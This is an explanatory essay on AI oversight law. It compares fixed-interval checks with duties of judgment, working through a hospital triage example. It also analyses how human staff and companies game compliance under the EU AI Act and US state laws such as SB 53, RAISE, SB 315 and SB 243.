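# Fixed-interval checks and duties of judgment in AI oversight: how each is enforced and gamed

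## Two ways to write an oversight duty, and how current AI laws use them

Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence often require people to monitor an AI system once it is in use. Drafters can write this duty in two ways. A fixed-interval check is one that someone must carry out and record at set times, whatever the state of the system. A duty of judgment is an open-ended obligation whose content depends on the circumstances, such as "effective oversight" or the "reasonable care" at the centre of the AI law Colorado passed in 2024. Lawyers draw the same contrast between rules and standards. A rule sets in advance what people must do, while a standard leaves that for someone to judge, usually after they have acted.

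A missed fixed-interval check is easy to prove, but people can complete a check without achieving anything. A duty of judgment covers far more of what can go wrong with an AI system, but it is hard to enforce until something has gone wrong.

### One hospital, two clauses

A hospital's emergency department might use an AI tool to sort arriving patients by urgency. The tool reads the nurse's notes and the patient's vital signs and proposes a category from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait). The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The company that built the tool is the developer, which EU law calls the "provider". The triage nurse who sees the proposal is an overseer, a person who watches an AI system or reviews its outputs and may override it.

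A hospital's lawyers could write an AI oversight clause as a fixed-interval check, such as "review 50 outputs every Monday and file the result", or as a duty of judgment, such as "ensure effective human oversight".

Now suppose the developer updates the model on a Tuesday, and the new version puts some heart attacks in category 4. The Monday clause doesn't require anyone to check until six days later, and even then 50 cases may not be enough. If the fault affects 1 patient in 100 and the reviewer draws the cases at random, the chance that the sample includes an affected patient is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. After three Mondays it is about 78%. These are the chances of catching the fault only if the reviewer recognises a wrong category on sight.

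The "effective oversight" clause, as written, has no such gap. A hospital that took it seriously would ask the developer what had changed and closely review the first days' cases. But on Tuesday evening, an outsider could not tell that hospital from one that ignored the clause and did nothing.

As a third option, the lawyers could write "repeat the review within 24 hours of any model update". This is an event trigger, a condition such as an update or an incident that makes a check due regardless of the calendar. It closes the Tuesday gap, but somebody has to decide whether a reworded instruction to the model, or a new cut-off between categories 3 and 4, counts as an update. Usually the party that would have to do the extra work decides.

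Enforceability here means how far outsiders can notice a breach, prove it, attribute it to someone and sanction them. All four are fairly easy with the Monday clause. An inspector can see that the record for 14 October is missing from the folder, and its absence proves the breach. The rota shows who was on duty that Monday, and the law can set a fixed fine for each missed week.

The other clause is harder to enforce at every step. Outsiders will probably notice a breach only when a patient comes to harm. Proving it requires experts to argue about what effective oversight would have looked like that night. The blame could lie with the nurse, with the manager who put one nurse on a shift meant for three, or with the developer whose screen hid the tool's uncertainty. A court can still impose a heavy sanction, often much heavier than a fixed fine, but it comes late and is not very predictable.

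### Passing a check without doing its work

A complete folder proves that somebody filed 50 results every Monday, but not that anybody learned anything from them. It can mislead in different ways, which need different remedies.

Gaming a check means arranging conduct or records to pass it while defeating its purpose. For example, a department head who knows that the tool does badly with elderly patients might pick the Monday sample from sprained-ankle cases. The review takes place and the record is accurate, but the check is useless because it leaves out elderly patients.

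Empty compliance means doing what a rule requires without the attention or effect its author wanted, whether or not this is deliberate. For example, a nurse at the end of a night shift might open 50 cases, agree with them all in six minutes, and sincerely believe that she reviewed them.

A falsified record describes a check that did not take place. For example, somebody might fill in Monday's form on Thursday even though nobody did a review on Monday.

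If software draws the sample, the department head can no longer choose the ankle cases. Automatic time stamps expose the form filled in on Thursday. Neither measure would detect the problem with the tired nurse, because her log would be perfect. For that, the hospital would need a planted-error test, in which a supervisor inserts known errors into an overseer's work and measures how many the overseer catches. If five of the 50 cases carry a deliberately wrong category and she approves all five, the hospital learns that her Monday check isn't catching these errors.

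Duties of judgment also produce paperwork, but the deployer chooses what kind. The EU already has a duty to assign oversight to competent people. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for privacy and compliance staff, describes teams that assume an organisational chart is enough to meet it, though a chart shows only who is supposed to be watching. That account is a practitioner's impression rather than a survey, but it's easy to believe.

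### Who checks whom

People use "oversight" for at least three relationships, and they often switch between them when arguing about AI regulation. In the first layer, an overseer checks the AI, as when a nurse checks a triage tool. In the second, an auditor or regulator checks the deployer, or the developer if the law targets developers, as a health inspector checks a hospital. In the third, an outside body such as a legislature, court, public audit office or newspaper checks the regulator.

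Both forms of duty can appear in any layer. The Monday review is a fixed-interval check in the first layer. New York City's Local Law 144 creates one in the second by requiring a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. A statute that requires an agency to report to the legislature every January creates one in the third.

Evidence about one layer doesn't necessarily apply to another. A hospital that expects an inspector in March can tidy its files in February, but nobody expects an ordinary triage model's outputs to improve just before a scheduled check. So a finding that companies behave worse between predictable inspections doesn't by itself show that sampling software every Monday is a mistake. Similarly, an experiment in which bored people miss a machine's errors is relevant to the nurse. It may also be relevant to an inspector reading the hospital's files, but that would need a separate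 argument, because the inspector has a different task and different incentives, and the hospital may be trying to mislead her.

### The laws and their dates

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The heaviest concern "high-risk" systems, which a guide for company leaders in the National Law Review sorts into two groups. The first is sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The second is AI that works as a safety component in products the EU already regulates under Annex I, such as medical devices. In July 2026, a few weeks before the first of these duties would have applied, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. A triage tool could fall under either date, depending on whether it counts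 as a listed use or as part of a medical device.

In the United States the states have moved first. Three of them have similar statutes on "frontier" models, those whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, and put most of the duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue:

- California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, and most of it has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.
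- New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same starting date, but its main duties begin on 1 January 2028. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, by the account of a separate article in the National Law Review.

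California also regulates companion chatbots, which answer in a human-like way and can keep up a relationship with a user. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, dates from 13 October 2025 and applies to operators of chatbot platforms.

| Provision | Duty | Interval or trigger | Record required | Enforcer and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Art. 14 | Provider designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively | None | None in the article itself | National market surveillance authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems; up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover |
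| EU AI Act, Art. 14 (biometric identification) | Two people verify a match separately | Before anyone acts on the match | None in the article itself | As above |
| EU AI Act, Art. 26(2), (5), (6) | Deployer assigns competent overseers, monitors the system and suspends it if there is reason to see a risk | No interval; "without undue delay" once there is such a reason | Automatic logs, for at least six months | As above |
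| EU AI Act, Art. 26(10) | Deployer gets authorisation for after-the-fact biometric searches and reports on their use | In advance or within 48 hours; report yearly | Police-file entry for each use; annual report | As above |
| EU AI Act, Art. 72 | Provider monitors the system after sale | No interval | Monitoring plan in the technical documentation | Same authorities; Member States set penalties, and the AI Office can fine up to the same maximum |
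| California SB 53 | Developer reviews its safety framework | At least yearly | None of the review; changed framework published within 30 days | Attorney General; up to $1m per violation |
| California SB 53 | Developer summarises its assessments of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule it specifies | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services | As above |
| California SB 53 | Developer reports critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Incident report | As above |
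| New York RAISE Act | The same three duties, plus a disclosure statement | Yearly; three months or an agreed schedule; 72 or 24 hours; disclosure every two years | As in California, plus the statement | Attorney General; up to $1m, then $3m. For a missing statement, an office in the Department of Financial Services; $1,000 a day |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same duties as New York | As in New York, but disclosure yearly | As in New York | Attorney General; up to $1m, then $3m. For a missing statement, the state's emergency management agency; $1,000 a day |
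| Illinois SB 315 | Developer hires an independent auditor | Yearly from 2028 | Signed audit report; redacted copy published within 30 days | Attorney General; up to $1m, then $3m |
| California SB 243 | Operator reminds known minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | At least every three hours of continuing use | None for the reminders | Injured users; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
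| California SB 243 | Operator takes "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit output to known minors | None | None | As above |

### Europe: mostly judgment, with a few clocks

Article 14, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Human oversight*, requires providers to build high-risk systems that can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". This closely matches the hospital's second clause. According to the text reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits and "duly monitor" it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

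It is hard to see how a regulator would prove a breach of that last part, because it is unclear what would show that a nurse was insufficiently aware. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, treat enforcing this awareness requirement as a problem in its own right. They also point out that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly, and that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. In the hospital, a provider can put a warning about over-reliance on every screen, but the hospital decides whether the nurse has eight seconds or eighty to look at each case.

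The same article contains one countable rule, which requires two people to verify a biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* calls this the only place where the Act prescribes a specific number of people, and stresses that having one person confirm and a second countersign is not enough. Some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt. Strictly, the rule is an event trigger rather than a fixed-interval check, since it applies each time there is a match. Like checks in general, though, it can be met without careful scrutiny, because two officers can each glance at a face separately and confirm the match.

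Article 26 covers deployers, whose overseers need "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The article sets no number of overseers, hours of training or schedule of reviews, and it expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A deployer with "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. This duty is also triggered by an event, but the deployer must judge whether the event has occurred. A hospital that never checks its system may never have a reason to consider it a risk, although its separate duty to monitor should stop it from using that as an excuse.

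Later provisions do set fixed periods. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which makes it possible to reconstruct what the system did but doesn't oblige anyone to read them. The tightest time limits apply to "post-remote" biometric identification, which in practice means searching recorded footage for a suspect. Police must get authorisation in advance or within 48 hours, document each use in the case file, and report to the authorities every year.

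Article 26 also contains a safe harbour, a provision that presumes a duty has been met, or reduces liability, when someone completes listed steps. A bank that follows the internal-governance rules of EU financial law counts as having met its duty to monitor the AI system. Legislators wrote those rules for running a bank, and they may not lead anyone to look at the output of a credit-scoring model.

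Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale under a written plan. The original Act gave the European Commission the power to impose a binding template for that plan. The Omnibus removed that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Union cited "more flexibility" for providers as one reason. The postponement doesn't name Article 72, which is in a different chapter. But it covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so Article 72 seems to have little to apply to before December 2027.

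The Omnibus also loosened Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support" its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A regulator could in principle have checked compliance with the old duty by questioning staff. The new duty requires only that some measures exist, so evidence that staff were invited to training might well satisfy it.

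According to the recitals, the delay was due to late technical standards, late guidance and national authorities that were not yet in place. The people who would have to apply duties of judgment, with words like "effectively", therefore still lacked guidance on what those words required. Standards will presumably supply more specific steps, and some of Article 14 may then work like a checklist in practice.

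The transition rules also contain an event trigger that could matter for years. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date stays outside the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a provider that sold one copy before that date can keep selling identical copies. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Other systems have no such deadline, which gives their providers a reason to avoid significant changes, or at least to describe them as minor.

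### Three states and their frontier developers

The American frontier laws are more like the Monday clause in that they set many fixed time limits, such as a year, three months and 72 hours, but complying with them also takes a good deal of judgment.

Each of the three requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer must "review and, as appropriate, update" this framework at least once a year. The yearly review is mandatory but updating is left to judgment, so a company that rereads its framework every December and changes nothing has complied. The company reviews only the document, and doesn't have to look at any model to do so.

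This yearly review also lacks the record that makes fixed-interval checks easy to enforce. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, developers must publish material changes within 30 days, with a justification, but they need not document a review that leads to no change. The penalty clause covers missing or non-compliant documents, false statements, unreported incidents and a developer's failure to follow its own framework, but it doesn't mention missed reviews. To punish a skipped review, the Attorney General would have to fit it under one of those violations, probably by showing that the developer had broken its own published promise about updates.

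The requirement for quarterly summaries is similarly loose. Developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Read literally, this only requires a company to summarise the assessments it makes, and any duty to make them comes from what its own framework promises. California also lets the developer replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies itself. In the New York State Senate's version, the developer may request another schedule, but the state office has to agree to it. Illinois uses the Californian wording and adds "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", but it's unclear whether the agency must agree to the schedule or only to updates to it. New York's wording seems clearly the best of the three, because the developer can't change the interval alone.

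The states' deadlines for reporting incidents differ in length and in when the clock starts. California allows 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. Under California's wording, a company could plausibly argue that it was still investigating and had not yet discovered anything. The reasonable-belief standard makes the deadline easier to enforce, because an outsider can read the company's emails and judge what a reasonable person would have believed on a given day.

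Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Each developer's framework must describe how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so developers set their own threshold for when a modified model requires a report.

The most interesting device is a requirement that developers comply with their own frameworks. Legislatures can then avoid writing technical rules for a field that changes quickly, and the Attorney General still has definite text to enforce. The National Law Review article on Illinois warns developers that they face legal risk wherever their practices differ from their published commitments. The obvious response is to publish fewer definite commitments, since a promise of "regular testing" is much harder to breach than a promise to test every six weeks. New York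 limits this slightly by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, where California asks how they "approach" it.

None of the three laws contains a general duty of care towards the public. The California and New York legislatures say in their opening findings that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but this is a statement of intent, and the penalty clauses don't refer to it.

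Illinois adds the second layer, an annual independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* singles out this requirement as the notable difference from the other two laws. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, it must hire a third-party auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act, though the developer may insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking. Failing to have an audit is itself a ground for a penalty, and anyone can easily notice and prove that breach.

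The audit must happen on a fixed schedule, but its content depends on judgment. The auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assess its internal controls in detail, following "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are not yet settled for frontier AI. The audit does at least close the gap in the yearly framework review, since the auditor has to cover that requirement along with the others.

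Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. That seems right but incomplete, because the developer decides what its processes are intended to do. If a company faithfully followed a weak framework, the auditor would have to report substantial compliance. The Illinois General Assembly asks auditors to recommend ways to improve compliance, but not to judge whether the company set its risk thresholds in the right place.

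The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that these laws treat as large, a maximum first fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's figure for most high-risk breaches, 3%, would be $15 million. The best-drafted duty in these laws is the disclosure statement in New York and Illinois, which combines a fixed interval with an event trigger. Developers must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and sooner if ownership of the model or any reported information changes materially, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day of delay. However, the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people.

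The third layer is the annual reporting deadlines that all three states set for their own agencies. California's Office of Emergency Services must report every year from 2027 on the incidents it has reviewed, New York's new office from 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency from 2029. A legislature can see at once whether a report has arrived, but it will be harder to see whether the agency asked the right questions about any incident, because the reports contain aggregated and anonymised information.

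### A three-hour clock for chatbots

SB 243 has the shortest interval of all, and it puts both forms side by side in a single subdivision. For a user whom the operator "knows is a minor", the operator must show a notice "at least every three hours" during continuing use, with a reminder to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The next paragraph requires "reasonable measures" to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. (The notice isn't quite a fixed-interval check, because nobody examines anything. It's a recurring act aimed at the user, and whether such reminders change what users do is an experimental question.)

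The drafters probably had to use the vaguer duty for the more serious danger. A legislature can fully specify a reminder in one sentence, but it can't list in advance every way a chatbot might produce sexual content for a child, and any such list would be out of date within months. The drafters used two other techniques in the same section. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial whenever "a reasonable person" would take it for a human. They also may not let it engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content on suicide and self-harm and publish details of it.

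The three-hour notice is strong on three of the four parts of enforceability but weak on the fourth, the sanction. Anyone with a test account and a stopwatch can notice that it is missing, a screen recording can prove it, and only one operator can be responsible. The duty covers only users whom the operator knows to be minors, however, so an operator can narrow it by avoiding learning its users' ages. The California Legislature gave the right to sue to people who suffer "injury in fact as a result of a violation", and named no public enforcer in the chapter. The yearly report that operators owe the state from July 2027 counts referrals to crisis services, not three-hour notices. So a researcher who documents many missing notices has no claim of her own, and a parent who sues will have to show that a missing notice caused harm.

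## What the theory of rules and standards predicts

Economic analysis of rules and standards usually starts with Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Somebody has to work out what the law requires, either before people act (a rule) or afterwards (a standard), and Kaplow asks when it is cheaper to do so.

### Paying once or paying every time

A rule usually takes more work to create than a standard. Before a legislature can write "review 50 outputs every Monday", somebody has to find out whether 50 outputs are enough and whether a week is too long to wait, probably for several kinds of system. The legislature can write a standard such as "ensure effective human oversight" much faster because nobody has to answer those questions first.

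A standard costs more to use than a rule. Every deployer has to work out, usually with a lawyer, what "effective" means for its own system, and if a case reaches court, the judge has to work it out again with experts on both sides. Most of the cost of a rule is paid once, while the cost of a standard recurs each time someone applies it. This favours rules for frequent, similar situations and standards for rare or varied ones.

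Kaplow also argues that if people can easily find out how a rule applies to what they are about to do, they are more likely to follow it than to follow a standard whose content is decided later. A ward manager planning next week's rota can look up the Monday clause, but under a standard she would have to plan before a court had decided what it required.

Some invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Suppose a rule on overseeing triage tools costs $2 million to write and $5,000 for each deployer to follow. A standard costs $200,000 to write and $20,000 per deployer, mostly for legal advice. With *n* deployers, the totals are:

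- rule: $2,000,000 + $5,000*n*
- standard: $200,000 + $20,000*n*

The rule costs $1.8 million more than the standard at the start but saves $15,000 per deployer, so the two cost the same, $2.6 million, at 1,800,000 ÷ 15,000 = 120 deployers. The standard is cheaper with 50 deployers, at $1.2 million against $2.25 million, and the rule is cheaper with 1,000, at $7 million against $20.2 million.

This assumes that both forms protect patients equally well and go on doing so. But AI systems change, and a rule that drafters wrote for this year's tools may fit next year's badly. Hospitals then spend time on checks that no longer find anything, and miss faults that the drafters never thought of. Any cost of that misfit comes straight out of the $15,000 that the rule saves:

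| Cost of misfit per deployer | What the rule still saves per deployer | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $15,000 | 120 deployers |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | 180 deployers |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | 360 deployers |
| $14,000 | $1,000 | 1,800 deployers |
| $15,000 or more | Nothing | Never |

Towards the bottom of the table, the break-even point is very sensitive to the misfit. It rises fivefold when the misfit goes from $10,000 to $14,000, and it's hard to believe anyone could estimate the misfit of an AI rule that precisely. So a legislature can't use a calculation like this to choose between a rule and a standard. The calculation does suggest that how fast a rule goes out of date can matter more than what it costs to write.

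Lawmakers could also keep the rule up to date. If three revisions at $500,000 each removed the misfit entirely, the break-even point would be 220 deployers, which is better than leaving a $10,000 misfit in place. But the revisions would have to arrive on time, and the EU has just postponed its high-risk duties partly because its technical standards were late.

AI is an awkward case for this theory. Thousands of organisations use similar tools for similar jobs, which favours rules. But many of those tools run on the same few models, so an update by one developer can suddenly make the same rule wrong for all of them. In areas such as fire doors, the common situations are also stable, so a regulator can leave a good rule unchanged for years.

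A standard can become cheaper to follow as courts apply it. Once a court has held that approving 50 cases in six minutes isn't effective oversight, other hospitals don't need to pay a lawyer to find that out. But this only works if cases reach judgment and the courts publish their reasons. If companies settle every dispute privately, later deployers still have to guess what the standard requires.

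### Covering too much and too little

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. The Monday clause is both, because a hospital whose tool has worked without a fault or a change for two years still has to review 50 outputs a week, while a hospital whose tool changed on Tuesday can wait six days before its next review.

The computing threshold in the state frontier laws has the same weakness. A developer that trains a dangerous model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations escapes the duties, while one that trains a harmless model with slightly more has to meet them. The legislatures presumably accepted this because anyone can apply a number, whereas people would have argued about whether each release was a "dangerous model".

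A standard avoids the problem in principle, because the person applying it can ask directly whether the hospital was protecting its patients. But that person can still err in either direction, and nobody can tell in advance which.

Some of this comes from the rule's lack of detail rather than from the choice of a rule. Kaplow separates whether a law gets its content before or after people act from how detailed that content is, two questions that people tend to confuse. A drafter could require checks of 50 outputs every Monday, at least 15 of them from patients over 75, plus 200 more in the week after an update. That is still a rule, and it fits much better than the original. But the extra detail costs money to write and to follow, and it only covers problems that the drafter foresaw.

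### Detailed rules and the people who play them

Another drawback of detailed rules is that they show people exactly what they can get away with. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, describe this in nursing homes. The two Australian researchers and their team observed 59 inspections in Australia and 44 in the United States between 1988 and 1993. Most American inspectors had to check over a thousand regulations. The Australians had 31 broad standards, including whether staff respected residents' dignity and whether the home felt homelike.

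American administrators liked detailed protocols. As they saw it, "You can achieve paper compliance without real compliance." If an inspector counts how many residents take part in activities, staff can wheel in sleeping residents to raise the count. Homes also built paper trails to match the inspectors' forms. Australian inspectors had no set protocol, so managers had little to aim at except the outcomes themselves.

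The Australian inspectors rated homes consistently, although the researchers had expected such vague standards to produce erratic ratings. To check, the researchers sent an independent rater into about 50 homes alongside the government team, and the two sides rated each home without conferring. They gave the same rating on the "homelike environment" standard 88% of the time, and their total scores correlated at 0.93, out of a maximum of 1. In an American project in Wisconsin, state and federal teams visited the same 20 homes about a month apart and agreed on only 8% of the 437 deficiencies they cited.

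Braithwaite and Braithwaite think the number of rules caused much of the American inconsistency. Nobody can keep a thousand regulations in mind, so inspectors forgot some of them, and they decided that something was wrong before searching for a regulation to cite it under. Legislators had added rules to limit the inspectors' discretion, but in practice this gave inspectors more rules to choose from.

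The gap between the two countries is probably smaller than those figures suggest. The Australian 88% includes homes that both sides passed, while the American 8% leaves out everything on which both teams found no fault. If each American team had checked 500 standards in 20 homes, about 400 disagreements among the 10,000 pairs of ratings would mean 96% agreement. The researchers considered whether easy passes had inflated the Australian results, and noted that fewer than half of the homes passed on 12 of the 31 standards. It seems fairly safe to say that the Australian ratings were consistent, but the figures don't show how much more consistent they were than the American ones. In another American study, in which both teams were in the home at the same time, the deficiencies they cited overlapped by 58%.

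The Australian evidence is also limited. The study compared teams with a single rater within the same state, but the researchers suspected serious differences between states.

The most important detail for AI is that 93% of Australia's directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. When the researchers asked 410 of them to rate their own nursing homes, they agreed with the inspectors' ratings 92% of the time on average. The standards were vaguely worded, but the people using them agreed on what they meant. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the standards together, which probably also helped.

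Raban, in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, extends the argument beyond nursing homes, disputing that bright-line rules are generally more certain or predictable than terms such as "reasonableness". That view seems too optimistic for AI oversight at the moment. Most people have a decent idea of what a reasonable driver does because they have watched thousands of drivers, but hardly anybody has watched enough nurses using triage tools to know what a reasonable one does with a doubtful category 4.

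The main reply to the case against detailed rules is that vague duties favour organisations with good lawyers. In the invented example, a standard costs each deployer $20,000 in legal advice. A chain of 40 hospitals can share one opinion for $500 per hospital, while an independent clinic pays the full amount or guesses. If the clinic is too cautious, it may give up a useful tool. If it is not cautious enough, it learns this in court. A large company can also argue afterwards that closer checking would have been unreasonably expensive, an argument that would not excuse a missing Monday form under a fixed rule. The regulator will struggle to disprove it because the company holds the figures on its own costs.

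Good lawyers also help with detailed rules, because they find the gaps. Whether vagueness or loopholes are the greater danger depends on who has to obey. A handful of very rich frontier developers can afford to work out what a vague duty means and to hunt for loopholes in a detailed rule, so the theory tends to favour standards for them. It tends to favour rules for the thousands of clinics, schools and small employers that can't afford this legal work, since most of them aren't looking for loopholes and just want to know what to do.

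### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) reaches much the same conclusion for frontier developers. It treats the choice as a spectrum, with "AI systems should be safe and secure" near one end and a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol near the other. Different duties can sit at different points, and each can move over time.

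Their framework puts two questions to any proposed duty: how specific should it be at most, and who should specify it? The second is easy to overlook. A law can stay vague while a regulator, a standards body or the company itself fills in the detail. They apply the framework to nine safety practices:

- tying safeguards to a model's capabilities as these grow ("responsible capability scaling")
- evaluating models and red-teaming them, which means attacking them to find weaknesses
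- reporting on models and sharing information
- security, including protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- a structure for reporting vulnerabilities
- identifiers that mark material as AI-generated
- giving priority to research on AI's risks
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- controlling and auditing the data that goes into a model

No single level of detail would suit all nine. A legislature could already write a decent rule requiring a developer to have an address for vulnerability reports and to answer them within a set number of days, but a rule on how much research into risks is enough would be close to arbitrary.

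Overall, they recommend starting mostly with high-level principles, with rules for some requirements, and having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply. Governments should urgently build their own expertise, and the regime should probably become more rule-based over time. This approach is demanding because principles amount to self-regulation unless someone supervises how developers follow them.

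Schuett and colleagues say that anyone who rejects the assumptions behind this advice may prefer more rules. They assume that AI's risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are still immature. They also assume that companies are best placed to invent safety practices and can cope with regulatory uncertainty, but don't have incentives that match the public interest. Finally, they assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, but are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.

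The assumption about coping with uncertainty is the first to fail beyond frontier developers. It is plausible for a developer with $500 million in revenue but much less so for a clinic. So the advice doesn't carry over to deployers, who have to do most of the day-to-day oversight.

The state frontier laws follow part of this plan. Apart from Illinois, which has outside audits, they adopt the recommended flexibility with rather less of the close supervision that was supposed to go with it.

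The assumption that regulators can judge a company's practices is the most doubtful on the list when the practice is human oversight. A regulator can read a security plan or rerun a model evaluation, but would find it much harder to tell from outside whether a nurse would overrule a machine.

### What a regulator can see

The difficulty becomes clearer when the argument is broken into steps:

1. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a system that people are able to override. Having someone present isn't enough.
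2. As long as the system is right, an overseer who could override it and one who couldn't will approve the same outputs.
3. A regulator therefore sees only procedure, such as a record that the hospital assigned somebody and trained her.
4. Procedure is a poor guide to ability.
5. Regulators enforce what they can prove, and companies spend money on what regulators enforce.
6. So enforcement drifts towards procedure, and compliance drifts with it.

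*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) argues for the steps up to the poor guide. Andreas Bauer founded and runs a compliance and strategy consultancy, and declares this in the paper. Companies that worry about proving their oversight are natural customers for such a firm, though this interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

Bauer cites draft European Commission guidelines that say putting a person in the process doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn the output. Bauer also argues that people's ability to override a system declines when the system is good. That makes sense, since a nurse who sees one wrong category in a thousand cases gets very little practice at spotting errors.

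As evidence that procedure is a poor guide, Bauer points to an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5% were due to automation bias. These were trained people doing a task they knew, so a certificate of training wouldn't have told a regulator much about how they would do. (The figure is a share of their errors and not of all their decisions, so it doesn't mean that they deferred wrongly in nearly half of the cases.)

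The step about incentives is an assumption about how agencies and companies behave. The American nursing homes that matched their paperwork to the inspectors' forms are a good example, but the assumption needn't hold everywhere, because some regulators investigate beyond the paperwork and some companies care about more than avoiding fines.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a regulator can see only procedure. Ordinary records don't reveal ability, but a test with planted errors can. Suppose one nurse catches 90% of wrong categories and another catches 60%. Their logs will look nearly the same for months. If a supervisor plants just 20 errors in each nurse's work and sets the pass mark at 16, the better nurse passes about 96% of the time and the weaker one about 5% of the time. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and a regulator needs the power to run or order such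 a test. So the argument applies to regulators who inspect files, but much of it wouldn't apply under a law that made deployers test their overseers.

Bauer proposes a different remedy, a contract in which the provider promises its client a large payment if the human fallback fails. Only a provider with real oversight can afford that promise, so making it gives the client evidence of oversight that a training certificate doesn't provide.

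The promised payment must be small enough for the provider to pay and a court to enforce, but large enough to make up for failures the client can't prove. Suppose a failure costs a client $1 million and the client can prove it 60% of the time. If the promised payment were $1 million, the client would receive $600,000 on average, so covering the loss requires $1 million ÷ 0.6, or about $1.67 million. If the person or tool checking the work relies on the same AI model as the system, both may make the same mistake, which lowers the chance of proof and means the payment must be larger still.

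Courts are often unwilling to enforce an agreed payment well above the actual loss, which they may treat as a penalty. Since a 2015 Supreme Court decision, English courts have been more flexible, asking whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party who receives it. Bauer models what happens if courts come to accept working human oversight as such an interest. They will do so only if they see a market in which promises of oversight mean something, and that market will exist only if companies expect courts to enforce the promises. So a legal system can go on awarding only simple compensation indefinitely. It can also return to doing so if insurers withdraw cover for long enough, and in the model it doesn't recover when the cover returns.

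A proof checker has verified the core logic of the model, but its numbers come from calibration, not from data on real cases. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the interest. In the model, American contract law does not allow for the interest, so simple compensation is the only stable outcome, and at that level no promise can separate good providers from bad ones. The model therefore implies that the remedy doesn't work in the United States.

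Another problem is that the promise obliges the provider to pay the client, which in the triage example is the hospital. A patient whose heart attack was put in category 4 isn't a party to the contract, and the payment comes after the harm. Contractual liability may give providers a reason to maintain real oversight, but it doesn't replace a public duty.

### Safe harbours and Colorado's mixed law

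Rules go out of date and standards leave people guessing, so lawmakers may combine them. Colorado tried this in its 2024 Act, which covered AI systems that make or strongly influence important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems. Deployers also had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Developers and deployers who complied with the duties listed in the Act were presumed to have used reasonable care.

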